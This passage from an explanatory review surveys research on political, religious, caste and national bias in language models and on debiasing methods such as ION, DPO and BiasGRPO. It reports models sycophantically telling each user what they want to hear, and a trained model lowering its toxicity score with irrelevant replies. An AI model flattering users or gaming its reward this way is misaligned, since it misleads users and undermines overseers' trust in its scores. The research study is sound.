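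An average score would hide most of this, because a system that refuses everyone and a system that tells each side what it wants to hear can both average 5. Individual users cannot see it either, because the difference appears only when conversations are compared. The figures for systems that usually refuse are less reliable because they rest on few answers. Claude took a position in only 65 answers, too few to say reliably how far its views shifted with the user's.

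All six systems readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they have either learned their restraint on abortion or their developers have added it. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept to their position whatever the user thought, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Tailoring answers to the user is therefore mostly a problem where no settled answer exists. That makes it less damaging to the truth than copying a wrong majority, but people on opposite sides still come away with different impressions of what a neutral adviser thinks.

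A model can also respond to a description of the user and disregard the opinion the user states. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models news items with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, or both, and scored the models' commentary from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Models that responded strongly to the description tended to respond weakly to the opinion, and vice versa. For Llama 3.3, the gap between its shifts to the right and to the left was 4.6 points for descriptions and 10.3 for opinions. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points for descriptions and −5.2 for opinions, meaning that its commentary moved against the user's stated opinion. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-wing view, Kimi's commentary moved 6.9 points to the right.

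The prompt did say the analysis was for a user with this background, which invites some tailoring. But an opinion the user has just given is better evidence about him than any description of his group. Preferring the description is the same error the Bristol landlord made when he turned away a man he had met. Kimi would also have scored well on a sycophancy test that varies only the user's stated opinions.

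### Role-play or bias

If a prompt tells a model to be a conservative and it then reasons like a partisan, it may just be following the instruction. A novelist may want a bigoted character, and a researcher simulating an election needs voters who defend their side. On this view, the bias belongs to the people portrayed rather than to the model. Pate and colleagues found weak results for models without personas, which gives this view some support.

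The opposite view is that the model adds bias the prompt did not ask for. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested an early ChatGPT on reasoning problems to which the persona was irrelevant. When the prompt assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, scores were on average 33% lower than for an able-bodied one. Physical disability does not make anyone worse at such problems, so the lower scores reflected a stereotype. Lei's personas described jobs and interests without mentioning loyalty, so the favouritism also came from the models. The identity-blind instruction removed much of it while leaving the persona in place, which suggests that a model can play a character without giving extra trust to those who resemble it.

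As with the persona tests of sentiment, few of these studies compare the simulated partisans with real ones. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had six small models rate how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. When playing left-leaning users, the models gave an average of 3.4 to plain tweets and 2.4 to tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. When playing right-leaning users, they gave both kinds an average of 3.4. Conservatives may mind name-calling less, the manipulative tweets may have happened to favour their side, or the difference may be a caricature. In the pooled human experiments by Ditto and colleagues, liberals and conservatives had about equally strong double standards, though those experiments did not measure tolerance for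 loaded language.

Models can also portray partisans as too mild. *When Roles Fail* (2026) cites studies in which models drifted away from their assigned personas, and one in which simulated political debaters converged on left-leaning positions. Fu and colleagues found that a political persona changed a model's positions but had almost no effect on how far a user could then shift them. A committed conservative would presumably be harder to persuade than someone with no strong views, so the models seem to have learned partisans' opinions without their stubbornness.

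Both views are right about some uses. If someone asks a model to portray a partisan, partisan reasoning is part of the task, and the fault to look for is inaccuracy. If a developer gives an agent a background to make it more engaging and then has it check facts or choose between job applicants, the same reasoning is a bias, whatever the persona. Role-play also can't explain all the evidence, because Soffer's models followed wrong answers from other AI assistants when the prompt told the models only that they were AI assistants themselves, which is true.

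## Religious, caste and national bias in language models

Most of the groups in these experiments are invented or American. Religion, caste and nationality affect whom people marry, where they live and sometimes whether they survive, so a model's bias over these divisions can do more harm than a bias between invented groups such as Group Blue and Group Green. Researchers have studied these divisions less, and many of the existing tests are small or hard to interpret.

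### Muslims and violence

The best-known result comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), which tested GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers prompted it 100 times with "Two Muslims walked into a", which sounds like the start of a joke, and counted a completion as violent if it contained a word such as "bomb", "kill" or "shot". By this measure, 66% of the completions were violent, compared with about 15% when the prompt said "Christians". The violent completions varied in weapons and setting, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines.

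Counting words is a crude way to measure violence. The list also matched parts of words, so "ax" would match "relax", and a printed completion about two men ordering shots of vodka would count as violent. But the same list was used for every religion, so such errors cannot explain a 50-point gap.

Abid and colleagues then tried putting a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell to 46%, and with the six best adjectives it fell to 20%, still above the figure for Christians. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well because it steered the completions towards money and restaurant bills. The compliments seem to have changed what the completions were about more than what GPT-3 associated with Muslims.

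Training had a larger effect, but mainly on prompts that named the religion. OpenAI retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to make InstructGPT, an early example of preference training. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) gave InstructGPT the original kind of prompt and found few violent completions and only a weak anti-Muslim bias. When they replaced the religious labels with made-up full names typical of each religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims was clear. An early ChatGPT did about as badly with names. With the word "Muslim" it did much worse than InstructGPT but still better than GPT-3, partly because Hemmatian and colleagues used a stricter definition of violence. The training had apparently taught InstructGPT to be careful with the word "Muslim", and later development undid some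 of that.

There is little good evidence on how biased current models are. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which models also assess loan applications and summarise asylum claims that differ only in the person's religion. However, the paper labels the numbers in its main results table as illustrative placeholders, so they are not evidence. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had models write debate arguments in several languages. It reports that in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language, models applied more than 80% of the stereotypes about terrorism to Arabs, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. This is an imperfect measure of bias against Muslims, because many Arabs are not Muslims. It also shows only whom models associate with terrorism when that is the topic, not how often they bring it up.

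### Advice about changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, respond to a user who has belonged to one religion for life and now feels drawn to another. The prompts covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies.

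A model that treats two religions alike should encourage conversion about equally in either direction. Grok 4.20 scored 2 for encouragement when a Catholic was drawn to Buddhism and 7 when a Buddhist was drawn to Catholicism, an attraction it suggested might be God's grace. All 20 models were more encouraging about joining the Catholic Church than leaving it, and more encouraging about leaving Jehovah's Witnesses than joining them. On average, the models were nearly even on the two Muslim groups and even on Buddhism, but the average for Buddhism hides opposite biases. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 strongly disfavoured it.

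Unequal advice about different religions may be fair. For example, Jehovah's Witnesses shun some people who leave, and a good adviser might mention this to anyone thinking of joining. For reasons like this, Israelsen and colleagues do not call the differences bias. It is harder to think of a fact about Catholicism that would justify the preference that all 20 models share.

### Divisions within a religion

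Israelsen and colleagues listed Sunni and Shiite Muslims separately, and Catholics separately from two kinds of Protestant. But they averaged each group's scores over the 13 other groups, so the results do not show how a model responds to a Sunni who is drawn to Shia Islam. Few studies directly test for bias between branches of the same religion.

*SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar et al., 2026) tests 15 models on 88 questions on which Sunnis and Shias disagree, in English and Hindi. The two branches split over who should lead the Muslim community after Muhammad's death in 632, and about 85% of Muslims today are Sunni. One question asks whether all of Muhammad's companions were just, and each model had to choose between the Sunni answer, yes, and the Shia answer, no.

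The paper's data do not support its headline result, that models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o favoured Shia answers in English and Sunni answers in Hindi. In English, DeepSeek-V3 gave the Shia answer 56.2% of the time and GPT-4o 51.9%, but with 88 questions, tossing a coin would usually give between 40 and 60%. When Maheshwari and colleagues compared the answers question by question, DeepSeek-V3 switched from Shia to Sunni on 14 questions in Hindi and from Sunni to Shia on 19, a slight net shift towards Shia answers. Only three models shifted significantly. Two small Llama models moved towards Sunni answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards Shia ones, but none of these shifts would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests.

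The order of the answers may also affect the results. The Shia answer comes first in all four of the paper's sample questions, and the method described does not include shuffling the answers. If the order was fixed, a model that tends to pick the second option would appear to favor the Sunni answers.

The effect of the user's country is much too large to be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the Sunni answer to 9.1% of the English questions when the prompt added "I am from Iran", a mostly Shia country, and to 64.4% when it added "I am from Saudi Arabia". Grok-4-fast's rate rose from 8.9% to 80% in Hindi, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed near 80% for both countries. Adapting to the country will suit most users, but it gives an Iranian Sunni the other sect's rules without saying so. The problem may be smaller in practice, because the test forced models to choose one answer, while a good answer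 about the companions would explain that Sunnis and Shias disagree.

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) looked for favouritism among the four main schools of Sunni law, which Sunnis recognise as equally valid. It asked 26 models 800 questions in Arabic, each with four options in random order, one from each school. A model without a preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. The preferences it found varied from model to model. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) instead tests whether models can give each school's ruling, so every question has a right answer.

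The evidence on Catholics and Protestants is even thinner. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) tested 23 models for offensive stereotypes about hundreds of groups, including Catholics, Protestants, Sunnis and Shias. Most of the models are old, and the test measures whether a model links a group with insults, not whether it takes that group's side in a religious dispute.

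### Caste and religion in India

Caste is a system of inherited ranks, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits at the bottom. It originated in Hinduism but also exists among non-Hindu Indians. Indian law forbids caste discrimination and reserves some seats in parliament for the Scheduled Tribes and the Scheduled Castes, an official category that includes Dalits.

Most tests of caste bias pair a stereotype with its opposite. *Indian-BhED* (2023) has 229 such examples in English, about Dalits and Brahmins and about India's religions. In one pair from *IndiCASA* (2025), a professor's arrogance undermines her students' confidence, and the two sentences differ only in whether she is a Brahmin or a Shudra, the lowest of the four traditional orders. On these tests, a model shows no overall bias if it prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs.

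*AmchiBias* (2026), a test about groups in the state of Goa, found caste scores of 53.5 to 67.3% in English across five models, three of them significantly above 50%. Scores in Konkani, a language of Goa, were close to 50%, but two of the models understood Konkani so poorly that their scores are weak evidence about prejudice. *IndiBias* (2024) found that almost all the models tested associated upper castes with more pleasant words, in both English and Hindi. Maheshwari and colleagues cite *DECASTE*, a 2025 benchmark that documented caste stereotypes. Most of the models in *AmchiBias* and *IndiBias* are small and of an older type that fills in missing words, so these scores are a poor guide to how today's chatbots behave.

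In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and compared the characters with the census. Half of the prompts asked it to mention caste where relevant. General castes, the official category for people outside the disadvantaged groups, were over-represented by 54 percentage points in birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh and by 34 points in those set in Odisha. Hindus were also over-represented in all four states.

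Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The results were inconsistent. Asking for another birth story pushed General castes below their real share in Rajasthan but left them far above it in Uttar Pradesh. Hindu characters still dominated in three of the four states. The stories did become more varied in Odisha, but many called characters "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2% had invented caste names.

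GPT-4 Turbo also wrote about marriages between castes far more often than they happen, at roughly the rate that would result from choosing the bride's and groom's castes independently. If three groups make up 30, 45 and 25% of a population, the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups is about 65% (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75). Real couples cross caste lines much less often, because many families disapprove. A model could therefore include each caste in exactly its census proportion and still misrepresent how caste affects marriage.

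Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-take-all" effect. If a model follows the likeliest pattern each time it writes a story, a group with a modest majority in its training text can take up nearly all of its output. Adding more text about minorities would then help less than one might expect. This explanation is plausible, but they could not compare the stories with GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so they cannot say how much the model exaggerated the majority's share.

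Two recent papers, *IndiCASA* and *AMBEDKAR* (2025), try to reduce caste bias without retraining the chatbot itself. *IndiCASA* fine-tunes a separate program to detect stereotypes better. *AMBEDKAR* changes how a model chooses its words as it writes, and reports lower caste bias in models such as GPT-2 and GPT-OSS 20B. It also reports that DeepSeek V3 over-represents dominant castes such as Brahmins and under-represents marginalised groups such as Chamars.

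### When the language changes the answer

The number of people killed in a war doesn't depend on the language of the question, so a model should give the same figure in every language. Steinert and Kazenwadel, of the universities of Konstanz and Zurich, asked ChatGPT in Hebrew and Arabic about civilian casualties in the Middle East conflict. It gave significantly higher numbers in Arabic, according to the University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*.

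The likely reason is that Hebrew and Arabic sources report the same events differently, and a model answering in one language relies mostly on text in that language. The gap can arise even if the model has no overall bias toward either side. It shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. It also means that an Israeli and a Palestinian who ask the same chatbot may each find their own side's account confirmed.

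The language a model writes in can also change which group it stereotypes. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Llama 3 attached 85.5% of stereotypes about women's rights to Arabs in English, but 70.6% to Indians in Hindi. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Walker and Timoneda, who found that GPT models were more politically conservative in the languages of conservative societies.

### Models and their makers' countries

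*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in their answers differed by language and by the region the model came from. Training text may explain the regional differences, since a Chinese company presumably uses more Chinese writing.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open base models with the chat models their developers made from them. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. They asked each model which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' names and roles. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which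 the answers usually reversed between the two questions, as they should if the preference is real.

The table shows how much the four Chinese models favoured China in English, measured in log-odds. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
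| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved against China. Six of the seven models therefore moved toward their maker's side, but with so few models, this could be chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, most strongly against Japan and the United States and much less against Indonesia. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some instruction training.

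Qwen is good evidence that post-training can create a strong national slant, but the paper's title overstates the finding. Post-training also uses data, and the experiment does not show whether the slant came from people's ratings, the example answers or something else. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have biases that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. Waight and colleagues found that training a model on extra state-scripted text made it more favourable to China's institutions, so text can matter too. Perhaps pretraining teaches a model how several countries describe the same dispute, and post-training makes one version its default.

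The language of the prompt had less consistent effects here. Mistral's score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, but the comparison is not very reliable because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but overall the shift was not significantly larger than in the base models.

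A model can also favour countries for reasons unrelated to its maker's politics. The University of Oxford (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT repeatedly ranked richer, well-documented regions favourably. The University of Kentucky reports that the questions included "Where are people more beautiful?", which has no factual answer, and "Which country is safer?", which has at least a partly factual one.

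### Why a remedy for American parties may not carry over

A developer can check for bias between Democrats and Republicans by swapping the party names in a request and comparing the answers. Many other groups lack such well-known names, and a model's training data contains much less about them.

People's names often reveal their caste or sect, and models can sometimes infer it from them. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified members of the Scheduled Castes 93.3% of the time in Bihar but 56.0% in Rajasthan. For GLM-5-Turbo, the figures were 56.0% and 2.7%. In Lebanon, models did better with Shias and Armenian Orthodox Christians, who have distinctive names, than with Greek Orthodox and Greek Catholics, whose names have become alike. Removing the words "Dalit" or "Shia" from a job application therefore may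 not hide the applicant's group. Training that makes a model careful only when a group is explicitly named could fail in the way InstructGPT's did.

The force of an insult also varies by country. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (2024) gives the example of *za'ran*, "thugs", which is a strong insult in Lebanon but milder in Syria. *Shabbiha*, a word for militias that supported the Syrian government, is loaded in Syria but may mean little to a Lebanese reader. A filter trained on data from only one country, or a human rater who knows only one, will miss some abuse and flag some harmless remarks.

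Swapping labels also works only when the right answer is the same for both groups. If a Dalit and a Brahmin each ask whether they can stand for a parliamentary seat reserved for the Scheduled Castes, the correct answers differ, so training a model to answer both alike would make it wrong about the law. Caste is also a ranking, so a joke about Brahmins may not do as much or as little harm as the same joke about Dalits.

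People also disagree about which statements are neutral. *AMBEDKAR* has models complete a sentence about who formed India's nobility "by virtue of their physical power", and treats "Kshatriyas" as a harmful answer. Kshatriyas are the order traditionally associated with warriors and rulers, so a historian might call the answer accurate, while a critic might say it presents an unjust hierarchy as natural. Developers have to decide which view is right before they can train a model on it, and a rater who knows only American politics may not notice that a decision is needed.

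Even measuring the result is harder in languages with less training text. Elsafoury and Hartmann asked Flan-T5, an older Google model, to label 4,392 sentences in Egyptian Arabic. All of its answers were unusable when the instructions were in Arabic, but none were when the instructions were in English. In *AmchiBias*, two models built for Indian languages were 16 and 20 points less biased about local Goan groups than about groups known across India. The models may have been trained on too little text about the Goan groups to learn the stereotypes, in which case training them on more local text could make the bias worse.

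## Fine-tuning methods that target group bias

Once developers have decided what a fair answer looks like, they can train a model on examples of it. Filtering partisan text, as Hu and colleagues did, keeps a model from learning more bias, but developers starting with a finished base model must also reduce the bias it already has. Researchers have tried training models on neutral rewrites of hostile sentences, rewarding the least biased of several answers, and swapping the groups in a question. Most of these methods greatly improve a model's score on the test their designers chose. There is much less evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks, and in one study the training moved the error from one nationality to another.

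### How ION makes its training data

Prama and colleagues designed ION (Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization) to reduce the bias they had measured in sentences about "us" and "them". It has six steps:

1. A language model writes sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" under three personas: a conservative, a liberal and a default with no politics.
2. GPT-4.1 scores each sentence from 0 to 100 for favouritism or hostility, and the researchers keep only those above a threshold.
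3. GPT-4.1 writes a moral judgement of each remaining sentence, consisting of a stance and an explanation.
4. GPT-4.1 writes a neutral version that keeps the topic but drops the favouritism or hostility.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model to produce the neutral version when it receives the original sentence.
6. They apply DPO, with the neutral judgement as the preferred answer and the biased one as the rejected answer.

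The final dataset had 3,000 sentences, 500 of each kind for each persona. Prama and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma-2 and GPT-2.

The neutral versions are politer than the originals but not always fairer. One original reads "They are so naive about the dangers of socialism, it's almost cute." The rewrite says "they" have an optimistic view of socialism and pay little attention to its risks. This removes the mockery but keeps the claim that the other side overlooks the dangers. GPT-4.1 gave the original a bias score of 75. It gave 85 to a sentence in which "we" defend the equal legal protection of LGBTQ people, another case of conviction being scored as bias. A model trained on these examples may learn to tone down both mockery and conviction.

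It is also unclear which answers were used as the rejected ones in DPO. The paper describes the judgement in step 3 as calling a sentence moral or immoral, but the prompt it prints asks GPT-4.1 to say whether the sentence shows in-group or out-group bias, and why. If the researchers used those replies as the rejected answers, they trained the models against correctly pointing out bias. One passage also mentions neutral judgements that differ only in a character's gender, which is unrelated to ION. Anyone repeating the work would need the dataset itself.

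### The DPO objective

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

- x is the prompt, which in ION is the original sentence.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
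- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO began.
- β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

In this example, x is the sentence about socialism, and the probabilities and the β of 0.5 are invented. The reference model gives the neutral answer a probability of 0.02 and the biased one 0.12. Real answers of this length have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratios. When training starts, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0), or 0.69.

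Suppose training then moves both probabilities to 0.06. The ratios are now 3 for the neutral answer and 0.5 for the biased one. Their logarithms, 1.10 and −0.69, differ by 1.79. Half of that is 0.90, σ(0.90) is 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34.

The loss would be the same if both probabilities had fallen to 0.01, because the ratios would then be 1/2 and 1/12, and the first is again six times the second. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the neutral answer less likely, as long as the probability of the biased answer falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has judged. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the neutral answer directly, which is a good reason to combine it with DPO.

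### Results at each stage

The table shows average bias scores without a persona, first for "We are" sentences and then for "They are" sentences. The second row shows scores from few-shot prompting, here with three examples in the prompt and no training.

| Method | Llama 2 | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 75.4 | 68.7 / 65.7 | 64.5 / 56.7 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 49.9 / 59.9 | 65.3 / 62.5 | 62.5 / 47.7 |
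| Fine-tuning only | 37.2 / 28.5 | 28.5 / 33.5 | 27.8 / 28.7 |
| DPO only | 29.5 / 23.2 | 25.7 / 28.7 | 31.5 / 30.3 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO (ION) | 22.6 / 18.4 | 21.4 / 24.7 | 20.0 / 27.3 |

ION, which combines fine-tuning and DPO, lowered Llama's in-group score by 65% and its out-group score by 76%. It produced lower scores than either stage alone for all three models, all three personas and both kinds of sentence. DPO alone produced lower scores than fine-tuning alone in every comparison for Llama, but higher scores in every comparison for Gemma.

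Examples in the prompt did much less, lowering Llama's scores by at most about a fifth and the other two models' scores by at most 16%. With one, two or three examples, Llama's out-group score is always exactly 10.0 points higher than its in-group score, which is unlikely for averages of separately scored sentences.

The scores with political personas started higher and also fell. Llama's out-group score fell from 95.6 to 35.5 as a conservative and from 95.2 to 35.1 as a liberal. The personas kept some of their politics, since the conservative still wrote about tradition and values and the liberal about justice and equality. This suggests that a model could portray a partisan without the abuse.

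### How far the ION results can be trusted

GPT-4.1 chose, judged and rewrote the training sentences, then scored the trained models, so its standard of neutrality shaped both the training text and the results. People had checked its scoring on sentences from untrained models, but Prama and colleagues report no such check on sentences written after training. The test also used the same two sentence openings as the training data, so a large fall in the score was likely even if the models had learned only a milder way of finishing those sentences.

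A second measure looks more independent, but its before and after figures seem to come from different models. Using a dictionary that rates the happiness of words from 1 to 9, Prama and colleagues report that the gap between "We are" and "They are" sentences fell from 0.47 to 0.05. The paper earlier gives 0.47 as the gap for sentences from large models such as GPT-4.1, which were not trained with ION, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with ION.

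The models may also have shifted to different topics. After training, "excited", "pleased", "proud" and "family-owned" were prominent in the "We are" sentences, and these words are typical of company announcements. A model that writes about a family business will get a low bias score, but it has not necessarily become fairer when it writes about politics.

The paper measures only the language of the trained models' sentences. The variety of their vocabulary hardly changed, but the share of content words (as opposed to words like "the" and "of") fell from 0.52 to 0.45. The paper reports no test of whether the models could still answer questions or follow instructions.

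Leaving out such tests is risky because a method can remove bias by damaging the model. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, compared two ways of breaking the link between gender and profession in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Their own method cut the bias score by 99.5%. An earlier method called AttenD, which they retrained on their data, cut it slightly more, by 99.7%. But their method raised the error in predicting missing words only from 0.47 to 0.50, while AttenD raised it to 10.8, about what guessing words at random would produce.

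Another limit is that all three models are small, old and far weaker than the ones people use now. Newer models have had much more preference training, so they may have less of this bias to remove, or a small dataset may change them less.

None of this means that ION failed. Its scores fell far more than the few-shot scores under the same judge, so training clearly changed the sentences. The missing evidence is about behaviour. Researchers could give the models Chen's point-sharing task before and after ION, or Soffer's questions with a wrong majority. If an agent still gave its points to fellow Blues, the training would have improved only its manners. (Whether ION changes the circuits that produce the bias is a further question.)

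### Rewarding the least biased answer in a group

In DPO, a model learns only from answers collected in advance. Reinforcement learning lets it write its own answers and learn from their scores. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network called a critic, which predicts the score an answer will get. If an answer scores higher than the critic predicted, training makes the model more likely to give it.

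Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, replaced the critic with a comparison between answers. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which developers have mostly used for mathematics and programming. "Group" here means a set of answers to one prompt and has nothing to do with social groups. The model writes several answers, usually four in this study, and a reward model scores each one. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is:

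Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and r is the set of rewards for all answers to that prompt. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a higher reward means less bias. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training therefore encourages the least biased answer, even though all four are fairly biased.

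Reddy and colleagues argue that this approach suits bias because a loaded question rarely has one correct answer, and the model needs only to learn which of its own answers is better. They think that DPO learns too little from fixed pairs and that PPO's critic cannot predict such subjective scores reliably. Their PPO training supports the claim about the critic, whose error fell only from 0.25 to 0.21.

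GRPO can also magnify trivial differences between answers. Rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.801 and 0.802 would produce the same advantages as those in the example, although the answers are practically equal and all quite good. Here, many such differences may be noise, because the reward model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with an independent measure of attacks on people's identity. That was still the best result among the six scoring models Reddy and colleagues compared.

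Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier preference training, was trained on 20,999 prompts, including questions about race, religion and disability and the openings of real online comments. The first two rows of the table show average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Untrained Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | GRPO, 4 answers | GRPO, 8 answers |
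|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD (toxicity) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (toxicity) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| BBQ (stereotypes, % correct) | 27.5 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions, % correct) | 38.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

GRPO did best on all three bias tests, and accuracy on TruthfulQA did not fall. The largest improvement was on BOLD's prompts about religion, where toxicity fell from 0.070 to 0.030. The comparison was not quite even because GRPO used four answers per prompt in training and PPO used one. The better results with eight answers might also come partly from the extra training.

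The gain on BBQ is less impressive than it looks. Each question gives too little information to settle the answer, so the correct choice of the three is that it can't be determined. Random guessing would score 33%, and the version of GRPO with four answers still scored below that. The reward model was also trained partly on BBQ sentences, so BBQ was not a fully independent test.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much of the training data and also labelled sentences for the reward model. To check for circularity, Reddy and colleagues repeated the training with a reward model based on human labels. Toxicity on BOLD still fell, to 0.022, and accuracy on BBQ still rose, to 31.0%. The method therefore does not depend entirely on AI judges, though toxicity fell less with the human-based reward.

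Reddy and colleagues got different results when they trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. GRPO again reduced toxicity the most, but accuracy on BBQ fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, a larger drop than with DPO or PPO. They suggest that the data had too few ambiguous questions for Llama to learn from. That could explain a lack of improvement, but it doesn't easily explain a decline. All four versions of Llama scored exactly 95.47% on TruthfulQA, so that test may have been unable to detect harm to this model.

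A model can also achieve low toxicity by changing the subject. In reply to an online comment that there is a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO version of Phi-2 wrote that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues interpret this as refusing to accept a hateful premise. The reply is also irrelevant to the comment, and a reward model that scores only bias would not penalize that.

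BiasGRPO reduces abuse and stereotyping, which are closer to out-group hostility than to in-group favouritism. None of its tests places the model in a group, so the results do not show whether the model would favour its own group.

### Training on swapped groups

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training example with the groups swapped, which is meant to break the association between a group and a trait. For example, a sentence about a lazy Muslim is joined by one about a lazy Christian. A related method, counterfactual substitution, replaces some of the original examples with their swapped versions. Shrestha and Srinivasan cite a 2020 study by Marion Bartl and colleagues, who trained BERT on text with the genders swapped. This training removed more than 90% of the measured gender bias for professions dominated by men, but only 58% for those dominated by women.

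Gender swaps are relatively easy, but swapping political parties or castes can make a true sentence false. "Lincoln was a Republican president" becomes false if "Republican" is changed to "Democratic", and swapping "Dalit" and "Brahmin" in an account of caste discrimination turns the victims into the oppressors. Automatically swapping group names throughout the training data would therefore teach a model falsehoods about the groups it was meant to treat fairly. Swapping also leaves insults in the data, only spread evenly across the groups.

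Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, avoided some of these problems by swapping groups in questions and supplying the answers themselves. They took 385 questions that invite prejudice, such as whether farmers or politicians are more dishonest, and made six variants of each, for example by reversing the order of the groups, changing "dishonest" to "not honest", or presenting the question as purely hypothetical. They used Claude 3 Opus to filter out variants that changed the meaning. It rejected 41 of a sample of 534, mostly because reversing an attribute had changed the meaning, since "don't condemn Hitler", for instance, is not the same as "support Hitler".

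Salimian and colleagues paired every loaded question with a fixed reply, such as "No" or "I can't answer that", and mixed in the same number of ordinary factual questions. They fine-tuned three models and tested them on different questions of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of unbiased answers.

| Model | Before training | With examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
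| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 | 40.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.0 | 68.8 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.9 | 61.0 | 87.6 |

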